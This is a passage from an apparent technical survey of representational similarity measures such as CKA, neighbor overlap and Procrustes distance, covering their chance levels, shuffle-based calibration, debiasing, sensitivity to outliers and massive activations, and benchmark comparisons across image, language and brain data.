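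With the same 1,024 inputs, CKA between two unrelated representations could rise from 0.43 at a width of 768 to 0.80 at a width of 4,096. Reducing the chance level to 0.01 at a width of 4,096 would require about 400,000 inputs.

The score comes from the diagonals of the Gram matrices. At a width of 4,096, an input's inner product with itself is about 4,096, while the inner product of two different inputs is typically around 64, positive or negative. With 1,024 inputs, the diagonal holds only 1,024 of about a million entries but accounts for 80% of the sum of squared entries. Both models' Gram matrices have these large diagonal entries, so their cosine similarity is 0.80. Each diagonal entry compares an input only with itself, so it contains no information about which inputs a model treats as similar.

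Murphy and colleagues computed CKA between a random table with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns and other random tables with 10 to 250,000 columns. The score rose steeply with the number of columns. When two tables differ in width, the chance level is the geometric mean of their values of d/(d + n), where d is the number of columns and n is the number of rows. By this formula, the chance level rises from about 0.07 to 0.71 over that range.

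### Effective dimensions

Trained networks don't spread their variance evenly over all their coordinates, so d/(d + n) overstates their chance level. The relevant quantity is the effective dimension β, which is the squared sum of a Gram matrix's eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. It equals m when m directions carry equal variance and 1 when a single direction carries all of it. Josse and Holmes (2013), in *Tests of independence and Beyond*, a review of statistical measures of association, give the average CKA over all random pairings of the inputs:

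average CKA under random pairing = √(β_A · β_B) / (n − 1)

This formula is exact however the numbers were generated. For random representations of width 4,096 on 1,024 inputs, the effective dimension is about 818, and 818/1,023 gives the 0.80 in the table.

Models with a dominant direction have a much lower chance level. In the earlier example with a CKA of 0.83, each model had one direction with eigenvalue 10 and twenty with eigenvalue 1. The effective dimension is 30²/120 = 7.5, so with 1,024 inputs the chance level is only 0.007, whatever the width. Random pairing therefore can't explain the 0.83, and correcting for chance would barely change it, because the correction doesn't address the problem that a dominant direction creates.

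Width still affects chance scores in trained networks. Gröger and colleagues compared image models within two families, DINOv2 and AugReg, whose members differ in width but share their training data and objective. On the same 1,024 images, the upper end of the scores from random pairing correlated at 0.88 with the combined width of the two models.

Murphy and colleagues computed CKA between two image-recognition networks and brain scans of people who had viewed the same 720 images. Correctly paired data scored only slightly higher than data in which they had shuffled the scans, and random numbers gave different results from shuffled scans. They suggest that CKA picks up a general pattern typical of brain responses. Effective dimension may explain both results more simply. Shuffling the scans doesn't change their eigenvalues, so their effective dimension and the chance level given by the formula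 stay the same. Random numbers have different eigenvalues and therefore a different chance level.

### Why neighbor overlap starts so low

The chance level of neighbor overlap does not depend on width or effective dimension, because the measure counts exactly k neighbors per input in each model, regardless of how the model's variance is distributed.

Raw neighbor overlap is easier to compare across models of different sizes because researchers can use the same k for every pair, whereas each model has its own width. Raw overlap isn't comparable across studies that use different values of k or n. With 1,024 inputs, for example, the chance level is 0.098 at k=100, ten times as high as at k=10.

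The score also varies little around its average. If the inputs' overlaps were independent, the standard deviation of the score at k=10 and n=1,024 would be about 0.001. Gröger and colleagues point out that independence is an extra assumption, and hubs, which appear in many neighbor sets, would violate it.

### Searching for the best pair of layers

Both scores rise further when researchers compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest result. Two 12-layer models have 144 layer pairs, and two 32-layer models have 1,024. Even if no pair is related, the highest of 1,024 scores will tend to exceed the highest of 144.

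Gröger and colleagues derive a limit on this effect. Suppose that all pairs have the same average score μ under random pairing, and that the probability of a pair exceeding μ by t or more is at most exp(−t²/2σ²), where σ describes the spread. The probability that at least one of M pairs does so is then at most M times as large. This starts to fall below 1 only when t is larger than σ√(2 log M), which leads to the bound

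average of the highest score ≤ μ + 3σ√(log M)

The bound holds even if the scores of neighboring layers are strongly correlated, as they are in real networks. It grows slowly with the number of pairs. Going from 144 pairs to 1,024 raises the term after the plus sign by 18%.

The effect of searching many pairs for the highest score depends on σ, the standard deviation of chance scores. *Exact first moments of the RV coefficient by invariant orthogonal integration* (Bavaud, 2022) calculates the spread of linear CKA when one model's arrangement of the inputs is randomly oriented relative to the other's. The average is the same as under shuffling. When the effective dimensions are far below n, σ is about √2/n, or 0.0014 for 1,024 inputs, and searching 1,024 pairs adds at most about 0.011 to CKA. For neighbor overlap, a σ of 0.001 limits the best pair to about 0.018, compared with 0.0098 for a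 single pair. Bavaud also shows that the distribution of CKA is skewed toward high values when a few directions dominate both models, so the highest chance scores can exceed these figures. Even so, the search adds little compared with the 0.80 that width alone can produce.

Searching for the highest CKA can inflate the score more when chance levels differ between layers. The bound doesn't cover this case because it assumes a common average. If both layers in one pair have an effective dimension of 10 and both layers in another have 200, the pairs' chance levels on 1,024 inputs are about 0.01 and 0.20. The search will favor the second pair for that reason alone. Deeper models have more layers to search and are often wider.

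### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues propose one procedure that handles both width and layer search, for any similarity score. It works as follows.

1. Compute the statistic that the study will report, using the correct pairing of inputs. For a layer search, this is the highest score over all pairs of layers.
2. Shuffle the inputs of model B, so that A's representation of one input is paired with B's representation of another. Use the same shuffle for all of B's layers.
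3. Recompute the whole statistic on the shuffled data, including the search for the highest score.
4. Repeat the shuffling and recomputing K times.
5. Sort the K shuffled results together with the real one and take a value near the top as the threshold τ. With K = 200 and a 5% significance level, τ is the 191st of the 201 values.
6. Rescale the real score s so that τ becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

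calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

If the two models are unrelated, the correct pairing is one more random pairing, and its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 201 scores. The probability that it exceeds τ is therefore at most 5%. The test requires no formula for the chance level and no assumption about the distribution of the representations, but the inputs must be interchangeable. If the evaluation set contains several frames from each of many videos, for example, the researcher must use only shuffles that keep frames from the same video together.

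Applying the same shuffle to all of B's layers preserves the correlations between them, so the search covers as many effectively different scores as in the real comparison. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then picking the highest calibrated score wouldn't be enough. At a 5% level, about 51 of 1,024 unrelated pairs would exceed their own thresholds on average, and the search would pick the highest of these.

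Subtracting the threshold from the score would not be enough either. Suppose two models share a signal that accounts for half of the variance in each, the other half is independent noise, and both are spread evenly over the coordinates. With unlimited inputs, their CKA would be 0.25. With 1,024 inputs and a width of 4,096, the calculation used above for unrelated models gives about 0.85. Subtracting the chance level of 0.80 leaves 0.05, but dividing that by the remaining range of 0.20 recovers 0.25. Gröger and colleagues prove that uncorrected CKA approaches 1 as width grows while the number of inputs stays fixed.

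The same rescaling hardly changes neighbor overlap. A score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.018 becomes 0.14. This difference explains why Gröger and colleagues found that calibrating the scores of pretrained models removes most of the upward trend in CKA but not the one in neighbor overlap.

### Tests on synthetic representations

To test the procedure, Gröger and colleagues generated pairs of unrelated random tables with 128 to 4,096 inputs and widths of 128 to 2,048. They drew the numbers from a normal distribution and from two distributions with more extreme values. Raw CKA rose with the ratio of width to number of inputs, while calibrated CKA, computed with 200 shuffles per comparison, stayed at zero. The false positive rate was at or below the intended 5% in every configuration.

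They then added a shared signal to both tables and varied its strength. With calibration, the detection rate rose quickly as the signal grew stronger, so the low false-positive rate did not come from missing real relationships. A signal spread over five or ten directions remained detectable at higher noise levels than a signal in one direction. When noise completely masked the signal, raw scores were still around 0.4 to 0.6, while calibrated scores fell to nearly zero.

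The layer-search simulation compared pairs of synthetic models with 2 to 128 layers each. Every layer was independent noise, with eight times as many dimensions as there were inputs. The highest raw CKA between any two layers of a pair of models increased with the number of layers. Calibrating each pair of layers separately did not remove this increase, but calibrating the maximum itself did.

Calibration is also fast, so computing time is a poor reason to publish uncalibrated scores. Thresholds settled after about 50 shuffles, and Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200. Each shuffle only rearranges the rows and columns of an already computed Gram matrix, so 200 shuffles for CKA took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on an old consumer graphics card.

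These tests check whether calibration prevents unrelated representations from being mistaken for related ones. They are less useful for interpreting the size of a positive calibrated score. Gröger and colleagues note that representational similarity has no true scale to check the score against.

### Debiased CKA and the sampling of neurons

Statisticians had found a more specific remedy for CKA years earlier. The inflation comes from the diagonals of the Gram matrices, so Smilde and colleagues set them to zero before comparing the matrices. Josse and Holmes describe a simulation in which Smilde and colleagues gradually strengthened the relationship between two tables. The ordinary score rose only from 0.85 to 0.99, while the modified score ranged from 0 to 1.

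Debiased CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues added in an updated version of their paper, removes the diagonals and also adjusts the centering, which would otherwise bring back products of an input with itself. Its value can be slightly negative. In Murphy and colleagues' test with random tables of up to 250,000 columns, debiased CKA stayed near zero. On the brain scans, it was zero for shuffled data and slightly positive for correctly paired data. Gröger and colleagues found that it closely matches their calibrated CKA, so the two corrections are nearly interchangeable for a single pair of layers, but debiasing doesn't correct for a search across layers.

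Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that debiased CKA has an error of its own, in the opposite direction. It corrects for having only a sample of the possible inputs, but not for having only a sample of the neurons. If a researcher records Q neurons from each of two large populations that both have effective dimension γ, and each neuron's activity has the same variance, debiased CKA comes out at about

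true CKA × Q / (Q + γ − 1)

With 200 neurons and an effective dimension of 300, two perfectly aligned populations would score 0.40 instead of 1. The score is too low because CKA's denominator is too large. The denominator compares a population with itself, so it includes terms that pair each recorded neuron with itself.

Chun and colleagues remove these self-comparisons as well. They tested the new estimate on recordings from monkeys' visual cortex, splitting the electrodes in one brain region into two separate sets, for which the true CKA should be 1 on average. When the sets were small, ordinary and debiased CKA both fell well below 1, while the new estimate stayed close to 1. They also fault Murphy and colleagues for concluding that debiased CKA no longer depends on the number of neurons. Debiased CKA gives zero for random tables of any width because the true value is zero, and the number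 of neurons only changes the factor by which that value is multiplied.

This correction matters less for artificial networks, where researchers can usually record every unit in a layer. But Chun and colleagues' analysis raises a question about a test in which Gröger and colleagues gave the same inputs to two random networks with independent weights. Raw CKA rose with width while calibrated CKA stayed at zero, and Gröger and colleagues took the rise to be spurious. Chun and colleagues use nearly the same construction, two random linear maps of the same inputs, as an example in which the true CKA is 1. A wide enough random map roughly preserves the inner products between its inputs, so two such maps produce nearly the same Gram matrix and have similar representations even though their weights are unrelated. By the formula above, the debiased score is near zero if the width is far below the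 effective dimension of the inputs, and near 1 if it is far above. For linear networks, the zero in Gröger and colleagues' test must therefore depend on the sizes they chose.

### Centered kernel distance

Even Chun and colleagues' estimate of CKA is slightly wrong on average. Their method estimates the numerator and both parts of the denominator without bias, but taking the square root and dividing reintroduces some bias. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that CKA has no unbiased estimator. The same is true of squared Procrustes distance.

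They propose a distance that uses the same ingredients without dividing. Let ⟨A, B⟩ stand for the numerator of CKA, averaged over all possible inputs and neurons instead of only the sampled ones. The squared centered kernel distance is

CKD² = ⟨A, A⟩ + ⟨B, B⟩ − 2⟨A, B⟩

The distance is zero when the two models have the same centered inner products between all inputs. Each of its three terms has an unbiased estimate, and so does their sum. Harvey and colleagues had already studied this distance under another name and linked it to the average difference between what linear readouts can decode from two models.

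Xiong and colleagues also prove how quickly the estimate improves with more data. Let ε be 1/(number of inputs) + 1/(neurons from A) + 1/(neurons from B). The variance of the estimated CKD² is at most a constant times (CKD² · ε + ε²). This bound doesn't depend on the number of dimensions in which the inputs vary, so the estimate needn't get worse for complex inputs such as natural photographs. Adding only inputs eventually stops helping because the neuron terms in ε remain, and the same is true of adding only neurons because the input term remains. Xiong and colleagues therefore advise sampling about equal numbers of inputs and neurons. The variance followed the predicted pattern in random networks, in networks trained on photographs, and in recordings from two monkeys.

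However, the centered kernel distance depends on the scale of the activity. Doubling one model's coordinates changes this distance but not CKA, and two models with weak activity can be close together merely because all their inner products are small. This is a serious problem when comparing models from different developers, since their activations may differ in scale for reasons unrelated to what they encode. Dividing each model's Gram matrix by its estimated size would solve the problem but bring back the division that makes CKA hard to estimate. Xiong and colleagues leave normalization to future work and do not argue that researchers should prefer their distance to other measures.

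For large evaluation sets, the remaining bias in debiased CKA is probably a minor concern. Using uncorrected CKA with fewer inputs than units is a much bigger problem.

### Shared categories survive the shuffle

Shuffling all the inputs destroys every kind of relationship between two models. A score above the threshold therefore shows that the models are related in some way, but not whether they agree on fine distinctions or only on broad categories.

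Suppose an evaluation set contains 1,024 photographs in 16 categories of 64. Two models both separate the categories well but arrange the photographs within each category randomly and independently, so they agree only on the categories. A photograph's ten nearest neighbors then all come from the 63 others in its category, and each neighbor in one model has a 10/63 chance of also being a neighbor in the other. Neighbor overlap is therefore about 0.16, which is 16 times the chance level, and a permutation test with 200 shuffles would almost certainly give the smallest possible p-value, 1/201.

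This score happens to equal the best cross-modal score that Huh and colleagues reported, also with 1,024 inputs and k=10. Agreement on broad categories alone can therefore produce a score that high, even with a tiny p-value. Their models may still have agreed on more than broad categories, since Wikipedia images don't fall into 16 equal groups.

CKA would also be misleading here. It is 0.93 if the 16 categories are equally far apart and account for half of the variance in both models, with the other half spread evenly over 200 unrelated directions. The chance level is only about 0.05, so calibration barely changes the score.

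Two such models could make independent mistakes within each category even if their similarity score is highly significant. Calibration makes the score a better test of whether the representations are related at all, but the supervisor's value depends on how they are related.

A researcher can test for agreement finer than shared categories by shuffling inputs only within each category. Gröger and colleagues recommend such restricted shuffles as a safeguard for grouped data. In the example, the shuffled scores would then average 0.16 for neighbor overlap and about 0.93 for CKA, and both calibrated scores would be close to zero. The result depends on which categories the researcher holds fixed. If the only category is "animal", agreement on the difference between dogs and cats still raises the score above the threshold. If "dog" is its own category, only agreement about breeds or individual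 dogs can do so among the dog photographs.

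## Controlled tests on trained networks: do the scores respond to the right changes?

Algebra shows that one dominant direction or one outlier can control CKA, but not how much this matters in trained networks. Researchers have therefore tested similarity scores on changes for which they know the right answer in advance. A good score should hardly change when the representation changes but the network's behavior doesn't, and it should fall when the change affects what the network can do. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, call the first requirement specificity and the second sensitivity, by analogy with statistical tests.

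A developer who uses a score without specificity to choose a supervisor may think the supervisor is independent when it isn't, because such a score can make similar models look different. A score without sensitivity can make different models look alike, which may lead the developer to reject a useful supervisor.

### Moving points that the next layer can ignore

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, compared a representation with an altered copy of itself. In the copy, they moved some of the inputs a distance c in one common direction and left the rest in place. The next layer of a network ignores such a move completely if its weights are at right angles to that direction, so both versions can support identical behavior. Yet as c grows, CKA between them approaches

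CKA → ρ/(1 − ρ) · (‖m‖² / average ‖x‖²) · √β

Here ρ is the fraction of inputs that stayed in place, m is their average representation, and β is the effective dimension of the original representation. The average of ‖x‖² runs over all inputs.

The formula also applies when only one input moves. If the effective dimension is 100 and one input of average length moves far away from 9,999 others, CKA falls to about 0.001. An outlier in only one model pushes CKA toward 0 even if the two models' representations of every other input match, whereas the blank image in the earlier example pushed CKA toward 1 because it was an outlier in both models.

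Davari and colleagues first tested this on artificial data. They drew 10,000 points from each of two neighboring cubes in 1,000 dimensions and moved one cube away from the other. CKA between the original and shifted data soon fell below 0.2, and its limit, calculated from the formula, is about 0.11. Gaussian CKA fell too, except when it counted only very short distances, a version Kornblith and colleagues had found less informative. By a rough calculation, about a third of each point's ten nearest neighbors start out in the other cube, so neighbor overlap would fall only to about 0.7.

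They then used a network trained on CIFAR-10, of the kind Kornblith and colleagues had used for layer matching. They took the representations of 10,000 images from its last hidden layer and found the flat boundaries that best separate the classes, which sort about 91% of the images correctly. They then moved one class in a direction that crosses none of these boundaries. CKA between the original and altered representations dropped to nearly 0, although a single linear classifier could still sort both versions with over 90% accuracy. Moving just one image could also lower CKA, but the image had to move much farther.

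### Training a network toward a chosen score

Davari and colleagues made these moves by hand, then used training to find changes in a further experiment. They started from a network with 85.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and computed its CKA map, the table of scores between every pair of its layers. They then trained it further to keep its outputs close to the original ones while bringing its CKA map close to a target they chose. Whenever accuracy on separate images dropped too far, they reduced the weight on matching the target map.

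Pushing every pair of layers toward high similarity left accuracy at 85.5%, and pushing them all toward low similarity left it at 85.4%. Shaping the map of layer similarities into a Christmas tree, a carrot or a sword left accuracy at 85.3% or higher. The same procedure worked for Gaussian CKA, though accuracy fell somewhat further in one case, to 84.3%.

In the network with high similarity everywhere, training had moved a group of images from one class far away from all the others. The training goal did not specify this move, but it is the kind of change the formula describes.

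These maps compare layers within one network. Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal errors, but the first training goal kept the outputs close to the original ones, so the errors probably changed little. The result matters most when somebody wants a particular score. If a customer demanded a low CKA as proof that a supervisor is independent, a developer could probably train for a low CKA and leave the supervisor's mistakes unchanged. Davari and colleagues acknowledge that many applications may never encounter the changes they studied, but they advise particular caution with models whose training procedure is unknown, such as downloaded ones.

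Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, tested whether raising a similarity score also brings in useful information. They started from random numbers and adjusted them step by step to maximize their similarity to recordings from monkeys' brains. As the score rose, they measured how well a linear classifier could read facts about the monkeys' task from the numbers, such as whether an animal had to attend to color or to motion.

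On one set of recordings, CKA came close to 1 while the classifier was still clearly less accurate than on the real recordings. Cloos and colleagues also found no common threshold for a good score. They used the angular Procrustes score, a version of Procrustes distance rescaled so that 1 is a perfect match. A score above 0.5 was enough for the numbers to contain most of the information about the task on one set of recordings, but the score had to exceed 0.8 on another.

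They also pushed two scores toward different targets at once to see which combinations are possible. On the recordings they used, a high angular Procrustes score required a high CKA, but CKA could be high while the angular Procrustes score was much lower.

These results come from optimized noise rather than trained networks, and Cloos and colleagues note that the results partly reflect the optimization method. But when they replaced the recordings with random data that had the same variance in each direction, the optimization captured the directions at nearly the same scores. The distribution of variance across directions was therefore enough to predict which directions the optimization would capture at a given score.

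### A few inputs that dominate many layers

Ordinary training can produce similar effects unintentionally. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) reported that long runs of consecutive layers in very wide or very deep image classifiers have nearly identical representations according to CKA. These layers form a bright square, or "block structure", on a CKA map.

Two years later, *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traced the squares to a small group of images. In a 164-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, most images had small values along the dominant direction of the layers in the block, but a few had values orders of magnitude larger than the median. These few images had blue backgrounds in one training run and white backgrounds in another run of the same design with a different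 random seed.

When Nguyen and colleagues left out the 10% of images with the largest values, the block disappeared in all three runs they examined. In one run, leaving out 1% was enough. They also made plain images from the background color alone. Solid blue images activated the first network even more strongly than the photographs did, while solid white ones had much less effect. The second network showed the opposite pattern.

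The dominant images can therefore raise CKA within a network and lower it between networks. All the layers in the block respond strongly to the same images, so their CKA with each other is high, but the two networks have different dominant images, so CKA between them is low. Neither score is much evidence of how the networks arrange the other 90% of the images, where most of their mistakes could lie.

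Scaling each representation to length one helps less here than it did with a single outlier. Dominant images have long representations that also point in similar directions, and scaling removes only the difference in length. Nguyen and colleagues found that CKA with Gaussian or cosine similarity was also sensitive to the difference between dominant and other images, though linear CKA gave the strongest blocks.

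The block does not seem necessary for good performance. Nguyen and colleagues reduced it by randomly altering the colors of the training images, and eliminated it by penalizing the dominant direction, without making the network worse on new images. Networks that started from pretrained weights had weaker blocks and more consistent representations across training runs. A difference in CKA between two groups of models may therefore come from a training choice such as color augmentation.

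### Very large activations in language models

Later work found a comparable problem in language models. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), the first token (word or word fragment) of a text produces enormous activations in the middle layers of nearly every model tested, whatever that token is. Because the first token can attend only to itself, attention applies the same fixed linear map to it in every text. That map turns the token's representation toward a direction that the following steps amplify.

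*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that activations reached about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In models with very large activations in the middle layers, one or two directions accounted for 50% to 90% of the variance in those layers. In models without them, it took hundreds of directions.

A single token can dominate a comparison if researchers average activations over all the tokens in a text. In early trials for *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), this averaging gave a cosine similarity of about 1.000 for essentially any pair of words, including random pairs, so the study left out the first token. Centering would not necessarily solve the problem, because averaging a fixed spike in one token's activation over m tokens leaves 1/m of the spike, which is more for short texts than for long ones. Two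 models could then have a high CKA mainly because the averages in both vary with text length.

*Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) describes a different kind of large value in the last layer, found in coordinates that are extreme for most inputs rather than for particular tokens. These coordinates help a model predict common words, and many separately trained models develop them. Centering removes their constant part, but the remaining variation could still dominate CKA. A high score would then reflect a real similarity between the models, though perhaps little more than that they predict common words in the same contexts.

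Two models can have a CKA of 0.99 and still make different mistakes. In *LastOPD*, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied how to train a small "student" language model to imitate a larger "teacher". Before this training, middle layers of the student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and the teacher, Qwen3-4B, had a CKA of 0.99. Yet on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the student's accuracy was 24.5% and the teacher's was 82.9%, so the teacher must have been right where the student was wrong at least 58% of the time. Some of this gap may reflect how the student writes its answers, since ten steps of training raised its accuracy to 46%.

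Yang and colleagues attribute the high score to a few coordinates with massive activations, which they found in all five models they examined. Without these coordinates, different pairs of layers matched best, and CKA between the last layers was only 0.38.

When training pulled the student's internal states toward the teacher's, the student's accuracy peaked at 46% after ten steps and then collapsed to 11%, while the alignment score that the training was maximizing rose from 0.97 to 0.98. This score was a cosine similarity after a fixed projection, not CKA, and any score becomes less trustworthy once it is a training target. Massive activations do not fully explain the collapse, because removing them from the training goal lowered the final accuracy further, to 5.6%. Adding the usual signal from the teacher's word predictions prevented the collapse and raised accuracy to 54%.

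*How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) uses CKA to compare a language model's activations before and after changes to its input. As a precaution, it first removes the five coordinates with the highest variance. The choice of five is somewhat arbitrary. Removing individual coordinates also makes the score depend on how the representation happens to line up with the coordinate axes, whereas ordinary CKA is unaffected by rotation.

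### Deleting directions until the score responds

Ding and colleagues tested sensitivity by removing information from a representation. They deleted principal components one by one from the 768-dimensional last layer of the language model BERT, starting with those that carry the least variance. After each deletion, they compared what was left with the original. They counted a difference as detectable once it exceeded the average difference between two BERT models trained from different random seeds. To find out what the deletions destroyed, they trained linear classifiers on the representations to separate positive from negative movie reviews.

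| Measure | Components deleted before the difference was detectable | Classifier accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

The classifier was 80% accurate on the full representation, and guessing would give 50%. A representation could therefore lose more than half of this 30-point advantage while its CKA with the original stayed as high as the CKA between two training runs of the same model with different seeds.

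Projection-weighted CCA was the most sensitive measure, but it failed the specificity test. It rated the seventh layer of one BERT model as farther from the seventh layer of a model trained from a different seed than from any other layer of its own model. CKA did much better. It distinguished the seventh layer of the other model from layers only three positions away in the same model, while Procrustes distance needed a gap of four or five layers.

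Ding and colleagues then replaced these pass-or-fail tests with correlations. They chose the most accurate model or layer in a collection as a reference, then measured how dissimilar each of the others was to it and how much their accuracy differed. A good similarity measure should rank the others in about the same order as the differences in accuracy do.

No measure was best in every test. When the representations came from different layers and seeds, the rank correlation on the movie reviews was 0.91 for CKA and 0.89 for Procrustes distance. When they differed in seed and in the number of deleted components, it was 0.75 for CKA and 0.86 for Procrustes distance. Another collection had 100 BERT models that differed only in the random seed of their final training. Their accuracies on a set of misleading sentence pairs ranged from 0% to nearly 60%. The correlations with these accuracies were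 0.46 for CKA and 0.55 for Procrustes distance, although Ding and colleagues computed the representations on ordinary sentences.

No measure performed well in the hardest cases. Across 100 image classifiers trained from different seeds, the correlation with accuracy on corrupted images was 0.04 for CKA and 0.06 for Procrustes distance. A developer might well consider such models independent copies. Even a high correlation would have been limited evidence about supervision, because two models with the same accuracy may fail on different items.

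### Why the measures rank the same models differently

Adding a third model to the earlier example, where CKA was 0.83, shows how rankings can reverse. Models A and B share only their strong direction (eigenvalue 10), not their twenty weak ones (eigenvalue 1 each). Model C has the same eigenvalues but shares only the twenty weak directions with A. The Procrustes similarities and rough estimates of neighbor overlap use the same assumptions as before.

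| Compared with A | CKA | Procrustes similarity | Neighbor overlap, k=10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, which shares the strong direction | 0.83 | 0.33 | about 0.02 |
| C, which shares the twenty weak directions | 0.17 | 0.67 | about 0.3 |

B is closer to A than C is under CKA, but C is closer under the other two measures because they give more weight to the weak directions.

Cloos and colleagues confirmed on five sets of brain recordings that CKA and Procrustes similarity weight principal components differently. When they replaced one component at a time with noise of the same variance, the drop in CKA grew with the square of that component's variance, while the drop in Procrustes similarity grew in proportion to the variance. The angular Procrustes score is even more sensitive to weak components. In model A, replacing one of the weak directions would lower CKA from 1 to 0.99 but the angular Procrustes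 score from 1 to 0.84.

Similarity measures also give conflicting results for trained networks. Cloos and colleagues compared several kinds of recurrent networks, which process their input step by step, with recordings from two regions of the monkey brain. The choice of measure changed which networks scored as most similar to the recordings, and even whether the networks did better than simple baselines.

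*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a much broader comparison, covering 24 measures, 14 network designs and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Two of its six tests check whether similarity falls as models differ more in accuracy or in their individual outputs. Three check whether a measure can distinguish groups of models that were trained differently. The groups can differ in whether their training labels were correct or random, whether they had access to a "shortcut" (an artificial clue that gives away the answer), or how much the researchers altered the training inputs (augmentation). The last test checks whether layers become less similar the farther apart they are in a network.

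The table gives results for two of the designs, BERT on movie reviews and the image classifier ResNet18 on 100 classes of photographs. The neighbor measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of neighbors two sets share divided by the number of distinct neighbors in the two sets combined. If two sets of ten neighbors share five, overlap is 0.5 and Jaccard similarity is 5/15, or about 0.33.

| Test | CKA, text | Procrustes, text | Neighbors, text | CKA, images | Procrustes, images | Neighbors, images |
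|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | −0.06 | −0.14 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.21 | −0.11 |
| Difference in outputs | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Random labels | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Shortcuts | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Augmentation | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Order of layers | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

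The rows on accuracy, outputs and layers report rank correlations. In the other rows, 1 means that every pair of models from the same group scored higher than every pair from different groups. The value expected by chance in those rows is the share of pairs that belong to the same group, which would be 1/6 for five groups of five models.

On BERT, CKA was the best of the three at recognizing models trained on random labels, and the neighbor measure was the worst. For shortcuts, the order was reversed. Training on random labels probably changed how widely the representations spread out. A simple statistic of this spread, which ignores the identity of the inputs, scored 0.96 on the random-label test. Procrustes distance scored 0.86, but only 0.49 when Klabunde and colleagues first scaled both representations to the same overall size. A neighbor measure can't detect a change in overall spread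 because neighbor sets contain no information about it. It is less clear why the neighbor measure did better on shortcuts.

The test on individual outputs is the closest of the six to what a supervisor needs. None of the three measures had a correlation above 0.54 in that test. Ten models give only 45 pairs, so the gap between 0.30 and 0.36 on images is too small to justify preferring one measure over another. The models also differed only in their random seeds, whereas a supervisor may come from a different developer.

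Across all designs and datasets, CKA ranked first for text, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, which researchers had rarely used, was the best measure for images. Procrustes distance, which had looked most dependable in Ding and colleagues' tests, always ranked in the upper half but didn't stand out. Klabunde and colleagues' later benchmark therefore supports Ding and colleagues' finding that every measure has weaknesses, but not the idea that Procrustes distance is the best general choice. The benchmark tested only last-layer representations and did not vary each measure's settings, so the rankings could differ for the middle layers that convergence studies often use.

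### Alignment after one epoch

If networks become more similar because they approach the same solution to a task, their similarity should keep rising as they get better at it. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) tested this in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* with pairs of image classifiers trained from different random seeds. They compared the networks' layers after each of the first ten epochs, or passes through the training images, by rotating one representation to match the other as closely as possible and then computing the correlation between them.

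Nearly all of the eventual alignment appeared within the first epoch, long before accuracy leveled off. To check whether the two networks were simply passing through the same stages together, Kapoor and colleagues also compared early versions with a fully trained network. Most of the alignment again appeared in the first epoch. Vision Transformers and networks trained without labels showed a similar pattern.

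Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the training images and network design drive most of the alignment, and that the final solution to the task contributes little. They present this as a challenge to Huh and colleagues' explanation of convergence. But early alignment alone doesn't show that the task contributes little, because a network can learn a good deal about the task in one epoch of ImageNet, the larger of their two image collections, which contains more than a million labeled photographs. Networks trained without labels also align, so labels aren't necessary, but those networks still had an objective to learn. Early alignment also doesn't contradict the theorems of Yamins and Nayebi, which concern networks that have already solved a hard task, because some other process may bring networks close together much sooner.

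Training raised alignment most in the later layers. In the second half of the networks, the average Procrustes alignment was almost six times as high as in untrained networks. In the first half, it was about two and a half times as high, and the very first layers hardly changed. Kapoor and colleagues explain that the first layers compute nearly linear functions of the image even before training. This may account for an older result of Davari and colleagues, who compared a normally trained network with one that had memorized random labels and one that was untrained. CKA between the networks' early layers was fairly high, although the layers' filters looked very different and were not equally useful for classification. A high score between early layers may reflect little more than the fact that both networks received the same images.

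Kapoor and colleagues used Procrustes and related scores, not CKA or neighbor overlap. CKA gives even more weight to the strongest directions, so it might level off just as early, while neighbor overlap could keep changing as networks refine smaller distinctions. They also caution that the plateau may reflect the limits of their measures.

Language models from the Pythia family, whose developers released versions from many stages of training, showed a similar plateau. Alignment between models peaked after about 8 to 10 billion tokens of training text and then stayed level or fell slightly, even though the models' predictions kept improving up to 300 billion tokens.

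## Experiments that change the evaluation data

A similarity score depends on the evaluation set as well as on the models. Researchers can measure the evaluation set's effect by keeping the models fixed and changing the inputs.

### Similarity that comes from the inputs

In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made two damaged networks by adding strong random noise to every weight of a ResNet-18 image classifier pretrained on ImageNet. On 20 images from CIFAR-10, CKA between the first layers of the damaged networks was 0.99. It was lower, at 0.95, between the pretrained network and a copy trained further on CIFAR-10, even though these two working networks should have had similar early features.

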